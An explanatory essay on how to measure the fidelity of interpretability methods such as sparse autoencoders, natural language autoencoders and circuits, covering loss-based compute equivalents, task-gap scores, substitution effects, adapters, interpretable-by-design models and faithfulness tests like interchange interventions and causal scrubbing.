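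Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained these autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested what the descriptions revealed. All the scores improved early in training, but later the descriptions revealed less about how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. However, Qwen guessed an author's age or native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the author's own text, so the descriptions can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked.

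Measuring how much capability an NLA preserves would take fairly little compute. Researchers could replace the activation on one token in each of 10,000 passages and measure the loss on the next token. At 500 tokens per description, the verbalizer would write about 5 million tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million predictions. A reconstructor that sees only the last few words of each passage would be a useful baseline, because a description that preserves no more capability than a short quotation explains very little.

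## Does equal loss mean equal capability?

The conversion behind the 10% figure for GPT-4 matches the spliced model to an ordinary model only on average loss. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, so the spliced model's weaknesses may differ from those of an ordinary weaker model, which writes worse code and knows fewer facts.

### What an average hides

Averaging hides damage to rare skills in the loss, as it does in KL divergence. Suppose a model can balance chemical equations, and the skill matters on one token in 100,000. If losing the skill completely adds 5 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. On the Chinchilla curve, a model with a loss of 2.00 would then keep 99.9% of its equivalent training compute.

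A nearly harmless change can raise the loss far more. Suppose half of all tokens are easy, such as the second half of a familiar name, and the original model gives each of them a probability of 99%. A splice that lowers this to 98% leaves the model's top prediction unchanged but raises the average loss by 0.005 nats, a hundred times as much as losing the chemistry skill does. The table extends both examples.

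| Effect of the splice | Tokens affected | Rise in average loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys one rare skill | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 99.9% |
| Lowers easy tokens from 99% to 98% | 1 in 2 | 0.005 | 90% |
| Destroys 1,000 rare skills | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 38% |
| Lowers easy tokens from 99% to 90% | 1 in 2 | 0.048 | 39% |

The last two models would get almost the same fidelity score, even though one has lost a thousand skills and the other has lost none and is only less confident about easy words.

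An ordinary splicing test might not detect the loss of one rare skill. The test for Google's Gemma 3 models used about 2.1 million tokens, of which about 21 would need the chemistry skill. If the change in loss varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats (an invented figure), the average change would have a standard error of about 0.00014 nats, nearly three times the effect of losing the skill.

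Loss varies widely across the tokens of real text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the losses of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). Some of those tokens are probably unpredictable for any model. The easy tokens matter more for the rise in loss after a splice, because there are so many of them and the model has so much accuracy to lose on each.

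### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn discrete units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained models learn them in the same order, and larger models learn more of them.

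They also assumed that the frequency of use follows a power law. The $k$th skill on the list helps with a share of tokens

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. The loss that a model could still remove is then proportional to the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned. For a model with the first $n$ skills, adding up $p_k$ for every $k$ above $n$ gives approximately

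$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of a model that has every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size. The loss then falls with size as a power law, like the parameter term of the Chinchilla curve.

This lets us estimate what "10% of the compute" would mean in skills. In the earlier worked example, a splice raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.13 nats, and the ordinary model with the same loss had about 35% of the original's parameters. That model would therefore have about 35% of the original's skills and lack the rarest 65%. If each skill lowered the loss by 5 nats on the tokens where it helped, the missing skills would matter on only 2.6% of tokens.

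Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even, and some subtasks appeared much more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of one, which could mean that several skills help to predict each token. Some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss, but these drops could be noise, because the researchers had only one training run for each size. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that learning may not be discrete, or that larger models may learn different things instead of adding to what smaller models learn.

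*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Researchers still build on the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive a scaling law in which model size and the amount of unique text both limit how many skills a model can learn. The claim that models tend to learn rarer skills later seems safer than any particular count, so the 65% is only an illustration.

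### Which skills would an explanation drop?

An SAE might lose skills in the same order. Its training minimises the average reconstruction error, so a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 has little influence on the dictionary. With a limited number of latents, the SAE will mostly represent common features. A spliced model would then lose its rarest skills first, and comparing it with a model trained on less compute would be fair.

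But the SAE also makes errors on common tokens. After a splice, GPT-4's other layers keep all the facts and procedures stored in their weights, including some that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would never have learned. However, a splice could break an ability that even small models have, if that ability depended on a direction in activation space that contributed little to the reconstruction error. The spliced model could therefore be better than its equal-loss counterpart at obscure facts and worse at copying a name.

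Researchers could test this with losses they already have to compute. They would list the tokens on which the spliced model does much worse than the original, make the same list for the ordinary model of equal loss, and check how much the lists overlap. A large overlap would support the comparison with a less trained model.

Researchers could also average the damage by skill. Michaud and colleagues automatically grouped tokens by how the model's weights would have to change to predict each one better, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared mechanism. One group contained tokens that continue numbered sequences, and another contained line breaks in text with a fixed line length. If researchers measured the rise in loss within each group, they could see damage to a rare skill that the overall average would hide, but only if the method had found that skill.

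An explanation may omit some features without affecting the loss on any token. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks can gradually build internal features for a task while still performing poorly, then master it suddenly. An explanation of a half-trained network could leave out these features with little or no rise in loss, although they might be the best evidence that a new ability is about to appear.

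A large rise in loss can also leave the important skills intact. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. In a milder case, a spliced model might get worse at predicting the formatting of web pages but write equally good programs.

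Researchers who want to explain one dangerous ability have to test that ability itself, because the loss may not show whether an explanation preserves it. Suppose a new model has an ability that its predecessor lacked completely. An explanation of the new model might preserve the ability while raising the loss to the predecessor's level, or it might fail to preserve the ability and hardly raise the loss.

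### Does loss predict performance on tasks?

Among ordinary models, loss predicts performance fairly well. Raschka points out that the log-perplexity in OpenAI's chart measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but he finds that it still correlates remarkably well with how capable the models seem in practice.

Ivanov measured how loss relates to capability in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He computed each base model's loss on text newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and compared it with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A linear formula using the base model's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. The main result changed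 little when he measured loss on code, web text or other material.

These correlations come from models that reached their losses through training, and they may not hold for a spliced model, which reached its loss through damage. Similarly, an adult with a head injury might get the same overall test score as a ten-year-old but have a very different vocabulary.

Running benchmarks on the spliced model would test its capabilities directly, but most published tests measure only loss on web text. One exception is the test of transcoders in an image classifier, which measured classification accuracy. A similar test on a language model would be more useful if it included an ordinary model with the same loss as the spliced one. Comparing their scores in categories such as arithmetic, factual recall and translation would show whether the two models had similar strengths.

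Even models with equal benchmark scores can differ in which questions they answer correctly. This can happen when developers compress a model, storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them to make it cheaper to run. Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the compressed model answers 695. The compressed model might have got 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 55 right that the original got wrong. The score would fall by only half a percentage point, even though 115 answers had changed between right and wrong. The average loss could hide the same changes, because better predictions on some tokens offset worse predictions on others.

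KL divergence would register these changes but not show which ones matter, so researchers would still need to compare the answers one by one.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much can be learned about a model's capability from its loss. OpenAI's Pachocki argued that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He proposed using perplexity to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards. If he is right, a loss-based measure of explanations captures something close to a model's core capability.

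Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it alone as the basis for a limit on AI development. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

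| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses differ by no more than about 0.002, but the scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140.

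Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the training process reinforces the attempts that score well. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements at hard maths problems and software engineering. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

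Ivanov used a fit to roughly estimate the effect across companies. Among models with the same base-model loss, the capability score rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that improvement didn't require lower loss. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

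According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Even the lower bound may not hold for spliced models, because the evidence for it comes from undamaged models.

Loss can still be useful for testing explanations. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing how to compare different models, whereas a splice compares a model with an altered copy of itself. The dispute changes little for a base model that has had no reinforcement learning, but it is a problem for the models that people use.

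### Skills from reinforcement learning

If a splice removed only what a reasoning model such as o3 learned in reinforcement learning, the spliced model would behave like o3's base model. The base model probably predicts ordinary web text at least as well as o3, so the loss would not rise. The explanation would look perfect when measured by equivalent training compute, even though it had lost the abilities that distinguish o3 from GPT-4o.

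Base models would also no longer be a fair reference for the spliced model. A researcher could give every reference model the same reinforcement learning, but this would take more compute, and small models might gain less from it than large ones. The comparison would then depend on two amounts of compute instead of one.

One partial remedy is to measure fidelity on text that the reasoning model wrote while solving problems. The skills it learned in reinforcement learning would matter for a much larger share of tokens there than in web text. The KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions would show how much of the behaviour survived, but we couldn't use a pretraining curve to convert it into compute.

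Pretraining loss does seem to closely track how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more this way. Loss is therefore a better indicator of what a model can work out silently than of what it can achieve over thousands of written steps. Over those steps, a spliced model might notice and correct its mistakes, or the mistakes might accumulate until it could no longer reach the answer.

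### Measuring the gap on a task

Another approach is to choose a task that a strong model does much better than a weak one, then measure how much of the difference an explanation preserves:

$$\text{gap preserved} = \frac{S_{\text{splice}} - S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{strong}} - S_{\text{weak}}}$$

Suppose a weak model solves 20% of a set of coding problems and a strong model solves 50%. With an explanation spliced in, the strong model solves 40%. The explanation has preserved 20 of the 30 percentage points between the two models, or 67% of the gap. Saying that it preserved 80% of the strong model's performance would be misleading, because the weak model would already score 40% on that scale.

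This formula has the same form as loss recovered, but its zero point is a working model instead of a broken one. This addresses Gao's objection that GPT-2 would seem to recover most of GPT-4, because a spliced model no better than the weak model would score 0%. Researchers could use the same baseline with loss on ordinary text, but a task lets them choose the ability they care about.

A task score can also show damage that barely changes the average loss. Suppose a typical program in the coding test is 400 tokens long and one serious mistake ruins it. To lower the score from 50% to 40%, the splice would have to ruin a fifth of the programs that used to work, which takes only about one serious mistake per 1,800 tokens. If each mistake added 5 nats, the average loss would rise by less than 0.003 nats. If such mistakes were equally frequent in ordinary text, a model with a loss of 2.00 would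 keep 94% of its equivalent training compute, even though it had lost a third of its advantage in coding.

Loss can also rise while capability stays the same. If the splice made the model less confident but never changed its first choice, and the test always used that choice, the coding score would stay at 50% however much the loss rose.

The result depends on the weak model. The same spliced model would preserve 33% of the gap if the weak model solved 35% of the problems, but 75% if it solved 10%. The weak model should therefore come from the same family as the strong one, with similar training at both stages, and a report should state how much compute each had.

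With several reference models, researchers can convert the task score into compute. Suppose models trained with 1%, 10% and 100% of the compute solve 20%, 35% and 50% of the problems. If the spliced model solves 40%, interpolating on a logarithmic scale of compute gives about 22% of the compute. The same splice therefore preserves 67% of the gap or 22% of the compute. Neither number is comparable with the 10% for GPT-4, because that figure comes from loss on text.

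Small benchmarks make these figures imprecise. With 500 coding problems and independent errors in the three scores, the 95% range around 67% would run from about 49% to 84%. Using the same problems for all three models should narrow the range somewhat, because problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for the others.

It can help to keep only the problems that the strong model solves and the weak one doesn't, but the strong model will have solved some of them by luck and would fail on a second attempt even without a splice. Researchers should therefore run the unspliced strong model again on the selected problems. If it solves 90% of them the second time, a spliced model that solves 60% has preserved two-thirds of what the strong model can reliably do.

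A good result on one task supports a claim about that task only. An SAE trained mainly on code might preserve most of the gap in programming while losing nearly all of it in medicine. Task scores are also weak evidence about abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas loss on varied text includes some tokens that depend on them. Researchers would need both measures, with the task scores listed separately, because averaging them would again let a high score in one area hide a missing skill in another.

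## Does the loss come from the explanation or from the substitution?

A spliced model can do worse than the original for two reasons. The explanation may omit something that the later layers use, or it may contain everything they use but in a form unlike anything they received in training, so they process it badly. Only the first is a flaw in the explanation. The second is a side effect of the test, and it makes the explanation look less complete than it is.

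Substitution can disrupt a transformer through layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by roughly its overall size before each part of a layer reads it. Suppose one attention head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else adds up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so after normalisation everything else has length 0.8. If an explanation leaves out the head's contribution, the total has length 4 and everything else has length 1.0 after normalisation. Later layers then receive everything else 25% too strongly, even if the head's own contribution didn't matter.

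In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda wasn't sure whether the performance lost in ablation tests came from "some genuinely different algorithm" or from "some clumsiness in our ablations". He argued that any ablation pushes the model slightly off distribution. Replacing a head's output with its mean changes the scale in layer normalisation, and replacing it with an activation from another text may bring in strange information. Heads may also partly cancel each other, so changing one leaves the other uncorrected. But he agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

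Buck Shlegeris objected that he saw no reason to blame the ablation, since the explanation might be wrong in an important way. Ryan Greenblatt also worried that explanations leave out important details. He said that many neurons look roughly like detectors of French text but can't all be doing the same thing, so much of a neuron's usefulness is probably in the difference between its real activity and the activity predicted from the label. Still, he was willing in theory to let researchers retrain the rest of the model, or fit a linear function on top of the explanation, before measuring the loss.

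Greenblatt and Nanda disagreed more sharply about how high a score to demand. Greenblatt wanted explanations of large models to account for about 99% of performance. Nanda thought this would be "wild", because a model is probably made up of many heuristics that interact in complicated ways, and ablations add side effects. If he is right about the side effects, even a very good explanation might never reach 99% in a frozen model.

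### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined a result from earlier that year that had puzzled interpretability researchers. The original experiment compared two replacements for an activation vector $x$ in GPT-2 small's residual stream. One was the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The other was a random point at the same distance from $x$:

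$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \|\hat{x} - x\|\,u$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. Both replacements have the same squared error, but over 2 million tokens the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention layers, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Two controls ruled out simple causes of the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter than the original vectors, but shortening the originals by the same amount hardly changed the predictions. Replacing the activation at only one token did not remove the gap, so errors on neighbouring tokens reinforcing each other could not explain it.

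A random direction is a poor baseline, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs push the model into abnormal states. Real activations vary much more along some of the 768 dimensions than along others, and the model may hardly respond to the low-variance ones. A random error is spread over all of them, so much of it may have little effect. As a rough illustration, suppose the later layers respond equally to $d$ dimensions and not at all to the others, the SAE's errors fall entirely within those $d$, and KL grows with the square of the error. The SAE's errors would then increase KL $768/d$ times as much as random errors of the same size. A ratio of 2 would require $d = 384$, and a ratio of 4.5 would require a $d$ of about 170.

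Lee and Heimersheim therefore used more realistic errors. They took the difference between two real activations from other texts, or between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and scaled it to the size of the SAE's error. These errors generally did about as much harm as the SAE's. The match was almost exact at layer 6 but worse at some other layers.

An SAE's error therefore seems to do about as much damage as adding the same amount of content from unrelated text. This fits omission, or confusing one feature with another, better than disruption. Random errors presumably make an activation less realistic than SAE errors do, yet they do less harm, so an unfamiliar input is not enough to ruin the predictions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because adding the difference between two real activations to a third may also produce a vector that the model would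 never compute.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested more directly how the model responds to reconstructions. The researchers moved an activation towards a target in small steps and recorded where the model's response changed fastest. This happened at about step 41 for a real activation, step 41.5 for an SAE's reconstruction of one, and step 52 for a random target. GPT-2 small responds to a reconstruction almost as it does to a real activation, and the researchers attribute the small difference to lost information.

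SAE errors also seem too regular to be accidents of substitution. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, at fixed sparsity, larger dictionaries had less of the error that can be predicted linearly from the activation, while the rest stayed roughly constant. The researchers think the shrinking part contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet. Searching for a better combination of existing latents on each token reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%, which suggests the main problem is the dictionary rather than how the encoder selects latents from it.

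They found that adding back either part of the error recovers a proportional share of the loss. This finding can't settle the question, because adding back part of the error both restores missing information and moves the vector closer to one that the later layers normally receive.

### Training the SAE on the model's predictions

One way to reduce the damage is to train the SAE on what the test measures. Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve GPT-2 small's predictions instead of its activations. The table gives the rise in loss at three layers, with the number of active latents per token in brackets. The last column is for SAEs also trained with a penalty for distorting later activations.

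| Layer | Conventional SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end SAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18) | 0.043 (19) | 0.039 (18) |
| 6 | 0.228 (43) | 0.099 (40) | 0.124 (37) |
| 10 | 0.202 (75) | 0.131 (62) | 0.144 (70) |

End-to-end training removed 57% of the added loss at layers 2 and 6, and 35% at layer 10. On the Chinchilla curve, the improvement at layer 6 raises the equivalent training compute from 39% to 65%. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, since conventional SAEs hardly improved when Braun and colleagues gave them larger dictionaries or twice as much text.

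A lower loss did not mean that the SAE's features were more reliable. When Braun and colleagues retrained the SAEs from a different random start, the conventional ones learned similar features again, but the end-to-end ones learned quite different features. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same predictions. Adding the penalty made the end-to-end features repeatable. Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end features to influence the model's output more than conventional ones, since the training selects for influence on predictions, but found no such advantage.

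They also stretched each SAE's errors to see how much the model could tolerate. Along the error directions of end-to-end SAEs, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. That is a large error, since two real activations are on average 82 apart. End-to-end training seems to let the SAE make errors in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that briefly fine-tuning conventionally trained SAEs gives most of the benefit of end-to-end training. He fine-tuned them on a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error for the last 25 million tokens of training, which closed 20–50% of the gap in loss on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. This usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, though it did worse with 20 active latents. With 160 active latents, training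 on reconstruction alone did about as well as end-to-end training.

The benchmark results were mixed. RAVEL, a test in SAEBench, checks whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its location, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Fine-tuning improved the RAVEL scores of SAEs with the older ReLU design but lowered those of TopK SAEs. It also made the ReLU SAEs worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. SAEs that Karvonen trained entirely end to end had a similar loss to conventional SAEs that were then fine-tuned, but scored notably lower on RAVEL and several other tests. He suggests that end-to-end SAEs might represent the model's computation more faithfully but be harder to interpret with current methods. The lower scores would also be expected if these SAEs produced the same predictions through a different computation.

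### Adapting the model to the SAE

Greenblatt's suggestion was to leave the explanation alone and retrain the rest of the model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a small number of new weights. The method keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, then $B$ is 2,000 × $r$ and $A$ is $r$ × 2,000, where $r$ is called the rank. At rank 16, the correction's two matrices together contain 64,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in $W$.

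The researchers inserted existing Gemma Scope SAEs, trained the adapters on 15 million tokens and measured the loss on another million. The adapters closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss. Higher ranks helped, and longer training would probably close more of the gap because the adapters hadn't converged. The gains were largest for SAEs with few active latents or small dictionaries and for larger models, perhaps because the gap was larger to begin with.

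If adapters could close the same share of the gap for GPT-4, the equivalent training compute would rise from 10% to between 18% and 32%, based on the earlier estimate that GPT-4's SAE added about 0.2 nats to a loss of 2.16. This would be a large improvement, but most of the compute would still be lost.

Karvonen's experiments suggest that disruption, in a broad sense, caused some of the original loss. He tried fine-tuning the SAE, adapting the model, and adding a small linear correction after the SAE. Each helped, but combining them helped little more than fine-tuning alone, so they were probably all fixing the same error. On one Gemma SAE, a rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. A correction that small can't contain much knowledge about language, so it more likely fixes a consistent distortion, such as a direction that the SAE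 always rebuilds too weakly. If so, the features may be right even though the numbers attached to them are slightly off.

Adapters can also reduce the loss without improving the explanation, by compensating for what it leaves out. How much they can compensate depends on where the splice is. When an SAE replaces the whole residual stream at every position, later layers receive only the SAE's output, so adapters there can recover missing information only by inferring it from what remains. If the SAE dropped the feature for "this text is in French" but kept features for individual French words, an adapter could learn to infer the language from those words. A transcoder that replaces one MLP leaves more room for compensation, because the residual stream still carries the MLP's input to later layers, where an adapter could relearn part of the computation that the transcoder left out.

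Researchers could test for this by deleting a group of latents known to matter and retraining the adapters. If the adapted model recovered most of the lost capability, its adapters would be compensating for a gap in the explanation.

Adapters placed before the SAE can lower the loss by changing the activations so that more latents become active, which makes the explanation less sparse. Karvonen points out that this makes them suitable mainly for TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* avoided this problem with Gemma Scope's SAEs by changing only the layers after the SAE.

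Reporting the loss both with and without adapters makes sense. Without adapters, the rise in loss includes any disruption from the substitution, so it tends to overstate what the explanation omits. Adapters may fill in part of what the explanation omits, so the rise in loss measured with them may be an understatement.

The adapted model also differs from the one the researchers set out to explain, and the adapter's weights need explaining too. A developer could avoid this objection by releasing the adapted model with the SAE built in, so that the explanation described the model people used. But users would then have a weaker model, because the remaining rise in loss would be present in the released model and not only in tests.

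### Paying for interpretability during training

Some developers accept a loss of capability from the start and train models to be easier to understand. They then do not need to substitute an explanation for part of the model, and can instead measure how much capability the training constraint removes.

The scaling curve can also express this loss in terms of compute. Suppose an interpretable model reaches only 2.13 nats with compute that would take an ordinary model to 2.00. As in the earlier worked example, the ordinary model would need only 10% of that compute to reach 2.13, so the interpretable model needs ten times as much compute for the same performance. Unlike the loss from a splice, this loss can be recovered if the interpretable model also improves with scale, because its developer can use more compute until it matches the ordinary one.

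OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each part of such a model has few connections, which should make it easier to trace how the model computes an answer. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

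Matching a sparse model and an ordinary one on loss is a fair way to compare their circuits, but it ignores the compute each needs to reach that loss, which can differ greatly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) says only that weight-sparse models retain "some language modeling capability". It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and the ordinary Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained one at a time, a much larger fraction than in the ordinary models.

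OpenAI's researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They took an existing ordinary model and trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Training required the combined model to predict text well whichever mixture of sparse and ordinary layers it used. This brings back the problem of substitution, because a sparse layer might learn to work well with the ordinary layers around it without computing its output the same way as the layer it replaces.

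Guide Labs, which published *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), develops interpretable models and so has an interest in the result. It labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and placed a "concept module" between the main network and the final step that scores the next token. The module represents the network's last activation vector as the sum of three parts, one for labelled concepts, one for concepts the model learned on its own and one for the remainder. Because the final step is linear, researchers can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to every token's score.

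Guide Labs trained families of such models over a thousandfold range of compute and measured four properties: how well the module detected the labelled concepts, how well it separated them from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how closely the learned concepts matched their labels. All four improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more training text mainly improved the match with the labels. Curves fitted to smaller models predicted three of the properties fairly well for the company's 8-billion-parameter model, but its separation was better than predicted.

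Curves based on compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation between checkpoints, and curves that treated model size and training text separately explained 62–94%. Some of that increase is expected because the second kind of curve has five adjustable constants instead of three.

These results may not mean that the network as a whole becomes easier to understand as it grows. The concept module explains only the last step, from concepts to the next token, and the layers that compute the concepts can still be as opaque as those of any other transformer. Guide Labs also measured properties that its training method directly encourages. The study gives no figure for lost capability. To measure it, the company would have to train ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text and compare their losses with those of its own models.

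## How do these measures compare with tests of faithfulness?

Measures of lost capability compare outputs, and two different computations can produce the same output. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change values inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Most faithfulness tests were developed for circuits, which are sets of model parts, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that supposedly perform a particular task. A splice replaces the part of the model that an explanation covers and leaves the rest unchanged. The most common circuit test does the reverse, keeping the proposed circuit and replacing everything else.

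### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Let $S$ be the proposed circuit and $M$ a measure of how well the model performs the task, averaged over many prompts. Barez and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything outside } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{original model})}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{original model})}$$

The replacement values can be zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, and the choice affects the scores, as it does for loss recovered.

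Suppose three attention heads help a model close a bracket, and let $M$ be the model's score for the right bracket minus its score for a wrong one. The main head adds 3 to $M$ and a helper head adds 1, so $M$ is 4 in the original model. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 2 if the main head is missing.

| Proposed circuit | Margin with only the circuit | Sufficiency | Margin without the circuit | Necessity |
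|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main head | 3 | 75% | 3 | 25% |
| Backup head | 2 | 50% | 4 | 0% |
| Main and backup heads | 3 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
| All three heads | 4 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The main head accounts for three-quarters of the performance, but its necessity is only 25% because the backup head takes over when the main head is removed. The backup head has a sufficiency of 50% even though it contributes nothing on ordinary inputs. Either score alone would therefore be misleading. Barez and colleagues note that real models often have redundant pathways like this, which makes it hard for any circuit to score well on both.

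The last row shows that a circuit containing the whole model always gets a perfect score, so researchers also have to consider the circuit's size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts, and applies them to six circuits from earlier research.

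The formulas also assume that a broken model scores zero. If $M$ were accuracy on questions with two answers, a model that guessed would get about half of them right. An empty circuit would then count as 50% sufficient for a task the original model performs perfectly.

### Swapping values between inputs

Sufficiency and necessity show which parts of a model matter, but not what those parts compute. An interchange intervention tests what they compute by replacing a value in the model's computation on one input with the corresponding value from its computation on another.

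Consider a model that adds three digits. Someone proposes that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a particular group of activations, and then adds the third. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on 4 + 5 + 7 and record those activations.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but insert the recorded activations.
3. Compare the answer with the explanation's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the activations store the sum of the last two digits, the model will answer 13 (1 + 12). Both accounts predict the correct answer on every ordinary sum, so measuring loss could not distinguish them.

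*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps on which the model and the proposed algorithm give the same output. In this example, the wrong account would be right by coincidence on 6.7% of swaps between random sums. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm is an exact high-level description of the network, and a lower score measures how well the algorithm approximates it.

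A network may spread one quantity over many activations that also encode other quantities. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a version of the test that applies a reversible transformation to separate the quantity from the others, makes the swap, and then reverses the transformation. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a 2023 method of this kind made interchange tests practical for large language models.

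*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research) introduces causal scrubbing. Where an interchange test changes something that should affect the model's answer, causal scrubbing changes things that shouldn't if the explanation is right. Suppose the model is adding 1 + 2 + 3, and the explanation is that only the sum of the first two digits matters at the chosen place. Replacing the activations there with those from 3 + 0 + 8 should leave the answer at 6, because the first two digits still add up to 3. If the place actually holds the sum of the last two digits, the model will add 1 to 8 and answer 9.

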